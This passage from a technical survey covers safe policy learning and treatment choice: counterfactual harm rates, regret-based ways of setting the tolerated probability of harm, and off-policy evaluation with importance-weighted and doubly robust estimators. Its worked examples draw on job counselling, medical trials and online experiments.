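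*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the harm rate to sequences of decisions. In its example, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to one quarter.

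Their method subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each outcome and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm. A larger β gives up more of the average outcome to avoid harm. They show that a suitable β gives the same policy as capping the discounted total of harm rates directly. The cap limits how many people do worse, whereas δ limits how often the whole procedure picks a worse policy.

To get a single number instead of bounds, Li and colleagues have to assume how a person's two outcomes are related. With normal outcomes, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and a correlation ρ between the two, the harm rate is

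Φ(−Δ / √(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁)).

If the average gain Δ is 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, this gives 36% for ρ = 0, 31% for ρ = 0.5 and 13% for ρ = 0.9. Data on single outcomes cannot determine ρ, so they recommend trying a range of values.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The standard algorithm reached an average outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 0.268. With β = 5 and ρ = 0, the average outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 0.081. These harm rates are model estimates. They report 0.268 for the standard policy at every ρ they tried, although their formula depends on ρ, so we can learn little from the comparison about how much the assumed value of ρ matters.

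### Whether harm to individuals deserves extra weight

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, turn the medical principle "do no harm" into a utility function. Treating someone whom the treatment helps adds u_g, treating someone it harms subtracts u_l, and every treatment costs c. The share helped equals the average effect τ plus the harm rate H, so treating everyone in a group has an average utility of

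u_g(τ + H) − u_l H − c = u_g τ − (u_l − u_g)H − c.

If harm and benefit have equal weight, the decision does not depend on H, and an ordinary experiment is enough. If harm counts double and treatment is free, treating the group is worthwhile only when τ exceeds H. For the move to public counselling, τ is a little over 1 point and H could be anything up to 24.8%, so we cannot tell from the data whether the move meets that condition.

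Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy that minimizes the largest possible utility loss relative to a comparison policy. When they applied this method to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended rules varied substantially with the weights and the comparison policy.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives a case where the extra weight seems absurd. A player must choose between two guns, which kill with probability 1/6 and 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun "saves" the player with probability 6/42 and "kills" the player with probability 5/42. If a life saved counts half as much as a death caused, the switch scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this rule the player should choose the more dangerous gun.

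Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two snakebite antidotes. One fails in the sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. They would therefore average over pure chance within each person before applying the extra weight. For the guns this gives 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which favours the safer gun.

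Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the original weights in a different setting, cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would if a judge imposed bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm caused by the state's own coercion. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility when they are defined over both potential outcomes, including the one that never happens. They also argue that averaging within each person first removes the asymmetry that this step was meant to preserve.

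Coherence does not answer the objection about total harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will in general let more people die. Patients also almost never learn whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check from observed outcomes whether the policy achieved its aim. Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative definition, in which a treatment is harmful if it lowers the expected outcome for people with the same known characteristics. Their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the two definitions lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

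With more than two options, counting harmed individuals can also rank policies in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, 1/6 of patients die and the rest keep the latent disease.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- Weak antibiotics cure 1/6 without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form, which is still worse than latent disease.

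Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. But no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A hospital that switched whenever the change helped at least as many patients as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. This rule also ignores how much each patient is helped or harmed, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Koch and colleagues accept that such cycles can arise when the comparison changes with the available options. Scoring every candidate against one fixed baseline avoids them, because each candidate then has a single score.

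*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that with two options, every additive loss function, the kind an experiment can evaluate, ranks policies exactly as some ordinary loss function does. In a choice between two programmes, extra weight on individual harm therefore either has an effect that ordinary utilities could also express or depends on facts the data cannot supply.

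A service can still limit harm to groups it can observe. Cho and colleagues note that if everyone currently gets a programme and a safety test favours restricting it to people above a cutoff, the test has also shown that, on average, the programme harms those below the cutoff.

### Several outcomes at once

A counselling service may care about wages and job stability as well as re-employment. If it limits only a weighted sum of the outcomes, a gain in one can hide a loss in another. A programme that raises re-employment by 3 points and lowers the share still employed a year later by 2 points has a positive sum under equal weights. Satija and colleagues use the weights to choose among policies but apply the limit to every outcome:

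P(Δₖ(π̂) > −ζ for every outcome k) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Δₖ is the gain in outcome k. This protects each outcome even if the user has chosen the weights badly.

One method computes a separate lower confidence bound for each of d outcomes, with an error rate of δ/d. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is δ. With three outcomes and δ = 5%, each bound has an error rate of 1.67%, and the cutoff rises from 1.645 to 2.13 standard errors.

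Dividing by d is necessary if all the bounds must be right together, for instance because the service will publish them. It is stricter than necessary when the service tests a single candidate, chosen before the test, and adopts it only if every outcome passes. If that candidate lowers wages, the service can adopt it only when it passes the wage test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the other results. Each test can therefore use the full 5%. A service that adopted the candidate when any one of the three outcomes passed would have three chances to make a mistake, so it would need to divide by d.

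The difference matters because passing several tests is hard even for a good candidate. If the true gain is two standard errors on each of three outcomes and the estimates are independent, the candidate passes a single 5% test 64% of the time and all three 26% of the time. With the stricter cutoff, it passes all three only 9% of the time.

A candidate that leaves one outcome unchanged passes a 5% test on that outcome only 5% of the time, however much it improves the others. A margin solves this for outcomes the service wants to protect rather than improve. With a margin of three standard errors, an unchanged outcome passes 91% of the time.

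## Setting the tolerated probability of harm

So far δ has been a given number, usually 5%. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, points out that the conventional levels of 1%, 5% and 10% have no substantive justification, although drug regulators and many others base decisions on them. Since lowering δ means rejecting more good candidates, the choice should depend on the relative harm of adopting a worse policy and rejecting a better one. By that standard, 5% is too strict for many decisions but appropriate for some.

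### A cancer treatment and a conventional test

Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, imagines patients with a usually fatal cancer who live one year on average under the existing treatment. Researchers believe a new treatment will give them either four months or five years. They run a trial with the conventional error rates, a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better.

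The regret of a test is the probability of a mistake times the life lost through it. Manski compares the conventional test with one that swaps the two error rates:

| | New treatment is worse | New treatment is better |
|---|---|---|
| Life lost by a mistake | 8 months | 4 years |
| Regret with error rates of 5% and 20% | 12 days | 292 days |
| Regret with error rates of 20% and 5% | 49 days | 73 days |

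The swap cuts the largest regret from 292 days to 73. The conventional test has a low chance of a small loss, but only by allowing a large chance of a large one. It would still give patients longer lives on average if the new treatment had less than a one in seven chance of working, a threshold found by setting the average losses of the two tests equal.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) repeats the objection that hypothesis testing theory does not justify these error rates or account for the size of the losses. Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and many agree that setting it requires a value judgement.

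### The weight on harm that would justify 5%

The cancer example has only two possible gains. Usually the true gain could be any number, so we have to find the worst case for each kind of mistake. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) solves this problem for a planner who minds harmful adoptions more than missed gains.

Take the earlier rule that adopts a candidate when its normally distributed estimate exceeds z × s, where s is the standard error, and write d for the size of the true gain or loss in standard errors. The regret is then

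s × d × Φ(−z − d) for a harmful candidate,

s × d × Φ(z − d) for a good one.

Both expressions peak at a moderate d. Let A(z) and B(z) be their largest values, in standard errors. Raising z lowers A and raises B. A planner who counts harm K times as heavily wants to minimise the larger of K × A(z) and B(z). The minimum comes where the two are equal, so the weight that justifies a cutoff z is

K = B(z) / A(z).

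For the 5% test, z is 1.645. The worst harmful candidate is 0.41 standard errors below the baseline and passes 2% of the time, so A = 0.0082. The worst missed gain comes from a candidate 1.46 standard errors above the baseline, which fails 57% of the time, so B = 0.837. The ratio B/A is 102, which matches the figure Tetenov reports. He reports 970 for a 1% test. The same calculation gives the other rows in the table below.

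| δ | Largest regret from harm, A | Largest regret from missed gains, B | Weight K | Weight if all mistakes of a kind count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.170 | 0.170 | 1 | 1 |
| 34% | 0.094 | 0.282 | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.045 | 0.438 | 10 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.019 | 0.641 | 34 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.0082 | 0.837 | 102 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.0013 | 1.264 | 970 | 99 |

The last column gives the textbook justification for strict tests, in which any harmful adoption carries a penalty of K points and any missed gain a penalty of one point, whatever their size. The worst case is a candidate almost equal to the baseline, which the planner wrongly adopts with probability δ if it is slightly worse and wrongly rejects with probability 1 − δ if it is slightly better. The two expected penalties are equal when K is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 for a 5% test. If the penalties are instead proportional to the size of the loss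 or missed gain, mistakes about such candidates matter little, and a 5% test requires a K of 102. Under these proportional penalties, a planner who thinks a loss is three times as bad as a missed gain of the same size should use a 34% test.

These weights do not depend on the sample size. If the service has 100,000 clients and the standard error is 1 point, close to that of the French comparison of private and public counselling, a 5% test limits the average harm to about 8 jobs. However, the same test can miss an average gain of 840 jobs.

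Manski reports a similar gap for trials with a yes-or-no outcome and 145 patients in each arm. The largest regret was 5 percentage points for a 5% test and 1 point for a rule that picks the treatment with the better results. The normal formula gives almost exactly these figures when the standard error is 5.9 points, its maximum in such a trial.

The squared regret of Kitagawa and colleagues does not support a stricter cutoff either, because it treats harm and missed gains alike.

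### What Netflix's past experiments imply

The worst-case calculation uses no information about how good candidates usually are. Sudijono and colleagues prove that a company with a record of past experiments can combine that record with each new result and still use significance tests, changing only the cutoff. The one-sided p-value is the chance of an estimate at least as high as the observed one if the true gain were zero, so a candidate passes a safety test when its p-value is below δ. For any prior, and any utility that rises with the gain, adopting whenever posterior expected utility is positive is the same as adopting whenever the p-value is below some cutoff, because a higher estimate always makes higher gains more probable and so expected utility crosses zero only once.

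The right cutoff depends on the precision of the experiment. With a normal prior of mean μ and standard deviation τ, the cutoff for an experiment with standard error s is −μs/τ² standard errors. If μ is −0.5 and τ is 1, the corresponding tolerated probability of harm, δ, is 31% when s is 1 and 40% when s is 0.5. Larger experiments therefore have a lower cutoff. This gives teams a reason to ask for more participants than the company would choose to give them, though the incentive was weak at Netflix.

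For a Netflix experiment with 5 million participants, the best p-value cutoff was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05, assuming that testing and releasing ideas cost nothing. The 5% cutoff becomes optimal when releasing a change costs about nine times the size of the prior mean. Sudijono and colleagues equate this roughly with a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, which they consider realistic for only some ideas. Some of the burden of releasing a change is hard to see, such as the complexity it adds to the platform. The cost of the test does not affect the cutoff, because the company has already paid it when the results arrive, but it reduces the number of ideas worth testing.

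They also found that, with free releases, the 5% cutoff was optimal only if the company counted losses about 60 times as much as gains. This multiple depends on the prior. In the earlier example, where true gains and noise both follow N(0,1), it is about 20, and the release cost that would justify the 5% cutoff is 0.82 standard deviations of the true gains. Even the lowest of these multiples is far above an ordinary dislike of losses.

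Some experimenters defend strict cutoffs by arguing that a company will build later ideas on a false success. Sudijono and colleagues reply that a company can release a change on weak evidence and still require strong evidence before investing in further ideas based on it. They add that hardly anyone has studied how much false successes slow later innovation.

### Reasons for a stricter limit

**Harm that is hard to undo.** A service can retest a rejected candidate next year, but it may be unable to reverse a reform. Suppose a mistaken adoption lasts ten years and a mistaken rejection lasts one. Harm then counts ten times as heavily as a missed gain, which supports a 20% limit. A permanent loss, with future years discounted at 3% a year, equals about 33 years of loss and supports a limit of about 10%. Justifying a 5% limit on these grounds requires a permanent loss and a discount rate of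 about 1%. If the service can easily reverse an adoption but never retests rejected candidates, the same reasoning supports a limit above 50%.

Switching costs and unmeasured harm are reasons to demand a larger gain, but lowering δ is an unreliable way to do so. Suppose a candidate has side effects equivalent to a loss of 0.5 points that the experiment does not measure. With a standard error of 1 point, a 5% test requires an estimated gain of at least 1.645 points, well above the unmeasured loss. With a standard error of 0.1, it requires only 0.16 points. A candidate whose true gain on the measured outcome is 0.3 would then pass 91% of the time, although its full effect is a loss of 0.2. The protection therefore disappears as the data become more precise. Subtracting 0.5 from the estimated gain before the test accounts for the side effects at every sample size, and a known switching cost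 can be subtracted in the same way.

The size of the unmeasured effect is often unknown. Manski treats such cases as problems of partial identification, where even unlimited data would only narrow the answer to a range. For example, if a tenth of the participants drop out of a study with a yes-or-no outcome, the true success rate could lie anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) derives the rule that minimises worst-case regret when the unknown part could be a gain or a loss of equal size. If the range is narrow compared with the sampling error, the rule is to adopt the new policy when a weighted combination of the data is positive. If the range is wide, the rule is to adopt it with a probability between zero and one. So uncertainty in both directions does not favour the baseline. To favour the baseline, a service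 needs some reason to think that the hidden effects are mostly bad, and it can express that belief as a margin.

**Unreliable priors.** Adopting a candidate whenever its estimated improvement is positive minimises worst-case regret without a prior, so the rule is available to a cautious planner who might distrust any estimate of how good candidates usually are. Sudijono and colleagues extend this result from one candidate to many. Only a planner who considers the worst possible value and ignores missed gains gets a stricter rule, which is to adopt nothing whatever the data. Leonard Savage called this criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951.

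A strict limit can still protect against a bad pool of candidates. If the average gain in the N(0,1) example were −1 instead of zero, only 16% of candidates would improve on the baseline. Adopting on any positive estimate would then lose 0.020 per candidate, while the 5% test would gain 0.018. If the average gain is zero, the 5% test gains 0.139 less per candidate than adopting on any positive estimate. The 5% test therefore has the higher expected gain only if the chance of the bad pool is above 78%.

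**Proposers who profit from adoption.** The regret calculation takes the candidates as given, but a lenient test may attract worse ones. Tetenov models a regulator and a proposer who knows whether the innovation is good. A trial costs the proposer c, and approval is worth b. The regulator sets

δ = c / b.

A harmful innovation then passes with a probability below c/b, so its expected reward is less than the cost of a trial and the proposer does not run one. A good innovation passes with a probability above c/b, so a trial is worthwhile. The limit prevents harm by deterring proposers from testing bad candidates, so relaxing it would also change which candidates the regulator sees.

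In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) applies the formula to the last stage of drug trials, which he estimates cost $119.2 million on average. He has no direct figure for the profit from approval, so he uses the average research spending per approved drug, $802 million, which an earlier study found roughly equals profits. This gives a limit of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much as the average, which lowers their limit to 2.7%.

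This argument justifies a strict limit only when the supply of bad ideas is large and proposers have some idea of which ones are bad. A regulator with a prior over proposals would always choose a somewhat more lenient limit than c/b, accepting a few slightly harmful innovations so that more good ones pass. The two limits converge as the share of bad proposals approaches 100%.

According to the formula, a company can also deter bad ideas by charging more per experiment, which allows a higher δ. If a product team pays €100 to run an online experiment and earns a €10,000 bonus when the company adopts its idea, δ would have to be 1%. If the company charged the team €1,000 per experiment, a δ of 10% would deter bad ideas just as well, and more good ones would pass.

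A promise to other people may determine the tolerated probability of harm. For example, a service may have told its clients or a regulator that it will make a harmful change at most 5% of the time. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) note in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* that some econometricians treat such a limit as part of the decision-maker's preferences and look for the best rule within it.

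An organisation cannot use regret to decide whether to keep a promise to limit the probability of harm, but it can use regret to calculate the penalty for harm that the promise implies. In the N(0,1) example, the 5% cutoff is optimal for someone who assigns every harmful adoption a fixed penalty of 6.7 standard deviations of the true gains, on top of the loss itself. For the 20% cutoff, the penalty is 1.5 standard deviations. An organisation that has not yet made this promise could offer to cap the expected loss instead.

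### Adopt, reject or run another study

A candidate that fails a safety test may be harmful, or the experiment may have been too small to tell. The service keeps the baseline either way, but in the second case another study could be worth its cost. Epanomeritakis and Viviano analyse this choice for a planner who minimises worst-case regret. The planner first sees an estimate with standard error s, and can then pay c for a second, independent study. The best rule has three parts:

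- Adopt now if the estimate is at least τ* standard errors above zero.
- Reject now if it is at least τ* standard errors below zero.
- Otherwise run the second study, average the two estimates with weights according to their precision, and adopt if the result is positive.

The cutoff τ* rises as the second study becomes cheaper. It applies equally to adoption and rejection, so it doesn't reflect a special dislike of harm. If a second study is too expensive to consider, the rule is simply to adopt whenever the estimate is positive.

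By this reasoning, to justify the familiar cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, a second study as precise as the first would have to cost just 0.15% of a standard error, in the units of the gain. With a standard error of 1 point and 100,000 job seekers, that is the value of 1.5 jobs. If the second study revealed the true gain exactly, it could cost 7% of a standard error, or the value of 70 jobs. A follow-up that costs more justifies a lower cutoff.

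Epanomeritakis and Viviano suggest reporting the highest cost at which a second study would be worthwhile, which they call the A-value. The A-value is higher when the first result is less conclusive. It also rises with the standard error, because effects that cannot be distinguished from zero in a small study may be large. They calculated it for 42 cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout, benefits lasting a year and a second study as precise as the first. The median was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000. A follow-up costing $500,000 would be worthwhile for only three programmes, and for most of the others the existing evidence was good enough to act on.

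Their calculation leaves out the benefits lost while the second study runs, so it suits policies that will last much longer than the delay. It also doesn't limit the probability of harm. Because the rule treats gains and losses alike, it has a 50% chance of adopting a candidate that is exactly equal to the baseline. They also derive a version that weighs the two mistakes differently, but a service that has promised a particular δ would still need a safety test that accounts for both studies.

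### When the data make the worst case implausible

A minimax-regret rule minimises the largest possible regret. Its guarantee, like the limit δ, applies to the procedure, not to its result in one sample. Opocher notes that the worst case behind the guarantee may look implausible after seeing the data.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study when a decision-maker would want to abandon such a rule after seeing the results. A regulator, for example, might reject a drug that meets every published condition for approval. Lim and Park use the fact that a minimax-regret rule is also the best rule for someone with a particular prior, called the least favourable prior. Once the data arrive, the rule recommends the best action for someone who has updated that prior on the data. Anyone who finds the updated beliefs unreasonable has grounds to doubt the recommendation.

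With one candidate and equal weights on the two mistakes, the least favourable prior puts half its probability on a gain of 0.75 standard errors and half on an equal loss. If the estimate is 0.1 standard errors above zero, the chance that the candidate is good rises to 54% under this prior, so the rule is to adopt it. But if only one in ten similar candidates has been an improvement, the chance is about 11%, and adopting it would be a mistake. With gains and losses of the same size, the estimate would then have to exceed 1.46 standard errors to justify adoption, which corresponds to a limit of 7%. A poor record among similar candidates can therefore justify a fairly strict limit without any extra weight on harm.

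The conflict can also arise without a prior. Manski discusses acting as if the true gain lies within an interval estimated from the data, and minimising the largest regret over that interval. For the move from private to public counselling, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 0.35 points to a gain of 2.8. If the true gain lies in that range, the service could lose at most 0.35 by moving and forgo at most 2.8 by staying, so it should move unless it weights harm more than 8 times as heavily as forgone gains. Under the rule set before seeing the data, it should move at any weight up to about 33, because the estimate is about 1.27 standard errors above zero.

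Both figures depend on the method used to calculate them. A 95% interval would lower the 8 to about 5, while the 33 depends on worst cases that the results may have made unlikely. Lim and Park prefer criteria under which the planned decision is still the best one after the data arrive. Their criteria require the planner to have beliefs about which results are likely, but not about every possible state of the world. After seeing the results, the planner can use any statistical procedure, including one that assumes the worst case within a confidence region.

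### Choosing δ in practice

A service can choose δ in six steps, before it sees the results:

1. **Redefine the gain.** Subtract the cost of switching and any unmeasured harm that there is good reason to expect. Do not use δ to account for them.
2. **Compare the stakes.** Work out how long a harmful adoption would last and how long a missed gain would last, then add any extra weight that harm deserves for other reasons. The result is K, and the table of weights gives the matching δ. If contracts lock the service in for three years but it reviews rejected candidates every year, K is 3 and δ is 34%.
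3. **Use the record of similar candidates.** If there is a reliable one, choose the cutoff at which the posterior expected gain equals K times the posterior expected loss. With K = 3 and the N(0,1) example, this gives 27%. A worse record gives a lower figure.
4. **Check who benefits from adoption.** If proposers know more than the service does and profit from a pass, lower δ towards the ratio of their testing cost to their benefit, or make them pay more for tests.
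5. **Apply any promised limit.** If it is lower than the result so far, use it, and calculate how often a worthwhile candidate would fail.
6. **Price a second study.** Decide in advance which results would lead to one, and how the final test will keep to the limit.

In the French comparison, the service would adopt public counselling with K = 3 and a 34% limit. If closing the private programme were irreversible and K were 34, the limit would be 10% and the estimate would narrowly fail because its p-value is just above 0.10. The service would then have to compare the cost of another experiment with the value of settling the question.

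## Estimating the gain and its uncertainty from existing data

The tests so far have taken an estimated gain and its standard error as given. In the French experiment, both came from random assignment. Often, though, a service has only records of decisions it made under another rule, and nobody has ever used the candidate policy. The service can still estimate the candidate's value if past decisions varied enough that some people received what the candidate would have given them.

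### Weighting past records

Researchers call the rule that produced the records the logging policy. Let p(a|x) be the probability that it gave action a to a person with characteristics x. Importance weighting, also known as inverse propensity weighting, estimates the value of another policy π as

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × Yᵢ,

where Yᵢ is the outcome of person i and the ratio in brackets is that person's weight. If one older job seeker in five entered the public programme, each of them counts five times, to stand in for the four who did not. Averaged over samples, the estimate equals the true value, because action a turns up with probability p(a|x) and the weight divides by the same number.

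Suppose a service randomly placed 20% of its clients in the public programme and 80% in the private one, and recorded how many weeks each worked in the next six months. The baseline is private counselling for all, and the candidate moves everyone aged 36 or over to the public programme. Five invented records give these weights:

| Age | Programme | Probability of it | Weeks worked | Weight under the candidate | Weight under the baseline |
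|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Private | 0.8 | 12 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 31 | Private | 0.8 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 45 | Public | 0.2 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 52 | Private | 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 58 | Private | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 1.25 |

The candidate's estimated value is (1.25 × 12 + 1.25 × 10 + 5 × 14) / 5 = 19.5 weeks, although nobody in the table worked more than 14. The baseline's estimated value is 10 weeks, so the estimated gain is 9.5 weeks. The candidate's estimate is too high because its weights happen to average 1.5 instead of 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n lowers the estimate to 13 weeks and the gain to 3. This estimator is slightly biased in small samples, but its variance is usually much lower.

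The weights vary more when the logging policy is less similar to the candidate. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that their variance can easily become infinite with continuous actions, even normally distributed ones. If two policies choose doses from normal distributions with the same spread and means d standard deviations apart, the variance of the weights is exp(d²) − 1, which is 1.7 for d = 1 and about 8,100 for d = 3. If the means are equal but the candidate's variance is at least twice the logging policy's, the variance of the weights is infinite.

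The problem is worse for sequences of decisions, because the weight of a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose a counsellor chose between two actions by tossing a coin at each weekly meeting, and the candidate policy always prescribes the same one. After ten meetings, only one client in 1,024 has a record that matches the candidate throughout, and that client's weight is 1,024. After 26 meetings, only about one client in 67 million has a matching record.

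A partial remedy is to multiply each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it is received, since later actions cannot affect it. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance can still easily grow exponentially with the number of steps. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) give an example in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In 100,000 simulated trajectories of 20 steps, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion.

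### Adding predictions

A service could avoid weights altogether by fitting a model ŷ(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action for each person, then averaging the predictions for the actions the candidate would choose. This has a low variance, but any systematic error in the model passes straight into the estimate. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the two methods:

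V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ { ŷ(xᵢ, π) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p̂(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × (Yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }.

Here ŷ(xᵢ, π) is the average prediction over the candidate's actions, and p̂ is the estimated logging probability. The formula corrects the prediction with the weighted prediction errors. The estimator is called doubly robust because the errors average zero under any weights if the predictions are right on average, and the correction cancels any bias in the predictions if the weights are right.

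When both models are wrong, the bias of the doubly robust estimate for an action is the error in the prediction times the relative error in the probability. Suppose older job seekers would work 12 weeks on average in the public programme, but the model predicts 14. The service believes that 25% of them entered the programme, but 20% did. Predictions alone give 14 weeks, and weighting alone gives 12 × 0.20/0.25 = 9.6. The doubly robust estimate averages 14 + 0.8 × (12 − 14) = 12.4, so its bias is 0.4 weeks, compared with 2 and 2.4 for the other methods.

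In a randomised experiment with known probabilities, a poor outcome model adds noise but no bias, as long as the model comes from separate data. A flexible model partly memorises the outcomes in its training data, so its errors on those records are too small and the correction falls short. Cross-fitting solves this without giving up any data for good:

1. Split the records at random into, say, five parts.
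2. For each part, fit the models on the other four and use them to compute the terms in the formula.
3. Average the terms over all five parts.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) shows that cross-fitting removes overfitting bias when the estimating formula is also insensitive to small errors in the models, as the doubly robust formula is. In the simulations in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), doubly robust formulas often gave unreliable inferences without cross-fitting, and cross-fitting did little for formulas that were sensitive to these errors.

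The usual standard errors are valid only if the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, so neither model has to be very accurate by itself. For example, two errors of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, which equals 1/√n with 10,000 records.

Jiang and Li extend the estimator to sequences by applying it at each step, starting from the last one:

V̂ₜ = v̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

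Here ρₜ is the ratio of action probabilities at step t, rₜ is the reward, and q̂ is the predicted return from taking action aₜ in state sₜ and then following the candidate. v̂ averages q̂ over the candidate's actions. Good predictions remove the variance that comes from the logging policy's random choice of actions. But rewards and next states are also random, and the products of weights still magnify that variation, so even perfect predictions can leave a large variance in long sequences.

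### Estimating the difference directly

A service that wants to know whether to switch needs the gain, not the two values. Subtracting one doubly robust formula from the other gives

Δ̂ = (1/n) Σ { ŷ(xᵢ, π) − ŷ(xᵢ, π₀) + [(π(aᵢ|xᵢ) − π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)) / p̂(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × (Yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }.

If the two policies agree about a person, both parts are zero. Cho and colleagues use this estimator for cutoff policies, so only people between the old cutoff and the new one contribute. In the five-row example, suppose a model fitted on other data predicts 12 weeks in the public programme and 10 in the private one for anyone aged 36 or over.

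| Age | Difference in weights | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 × 14 = 70 | 2 + 5 × (14 − 12) = 12 |
| 52 | −1.25 | −1.25 × 8 = −10 | 2 − 1.25 × (8 − 10) = 4.5 |
| 58 | −1.25 | −1.25 × 10 = −12.5 | 2 − 1.25 × (10 − 10) = 2 |
| Average | | 9.5 | 3.7 |

The predictions alone give a gain of 1.2 weeks, because the predicted gain is 2 weeks for three of the five people. The doubly robust estimate is higher because the person in the public programme did better than predicted and one person in the private programme did worse. Its standard error is 2.2 weeks, compared with 15.3 for weighting alone, because the weights multiply prediction errors of a week or two instead of whole outcomes. Five records are far too few for a test, but the reason for the improvement is the same in large samples.

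Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, make the case for direct estimation in recommender systems, where a company wants to beat its production policy using data from a third, more random policy. The variance of the difference is

Var(V̂(π)) + Var(V̂(π₀)) − 2 Cov(V̂(π), V̂(π₀)).

When the covariance between the two policies' estimates is more than half the variance of the baseline's estimate, the gain can be estimated more precisely than the candidate's value alone. In simulations, estimating the gain directly detected true differences more often than the common practice of computing an interval for each policy and checking whether the two overlap. If both estimates have a standard error of 1 point, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the lead reaches 3.92 points. If the estimates also have a correlation of 0.9, a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at a lead of 0.88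 points.

The standard error of the estimated gain shrinks as the candidate and baseline policies agree on more people. In an experiment that assigns each programme to half the participants, the standard error is about 2σ√(d/n) if the predictions are good and the effect is fairly uniform. Here σ is the standard deviation of outcomes around their predictions, d is the share of people whom the policies treat differently, and n is the number of participants. For re-employment, σ is about 0.43. With 10,000 participants, the standard error is 0.87 percentage points for a candidate that changes everyone's programme and 0.27 for one that changes it for a tenth of them.

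However, a candidate that changes fewer decisions is not necessarily easier to adopt. If each person whose decision changes gains 2 points, changing decisions for a tenth of the population raises the average by only 0.2 points. That candidate would pass a 5% test 18% of the time, compared with 75% for one that changes everyone's decision. Narrowing the change helps when it leaves out people who gain little or nothing, because the error in the estimated gain then falls faster than the gain itself.

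In sequential problems, two policies that differ at one meeting and agree afterwards can still have different results at later meetings, because clients may by then be in different states. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore estimates how much more or less often the candidate policy visits each state than a reference policy. The gain then has two parts, one from visiting different states and the other from acting differently in the same state.

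### From the estimate to a lower bound

The remaining step is to subtract a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest way to get a margin that is valid at every sample size, gives the lower bound

average − B√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where B is the width of the range in which every term must lie. The margin depends on the most extreme term possible, even if nothing like it ever occurs. With importance weights this can be ruinous. Thomas and colleagues compared four bounds of this type on the mountain-car data, where true returns lie between 0 and 1:

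| Bound | What the margin mainly depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | The largest possible term | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The sample variance and the largest possible term | −129,703 |
| Anderson | The whole observed distribution | 0.055 |
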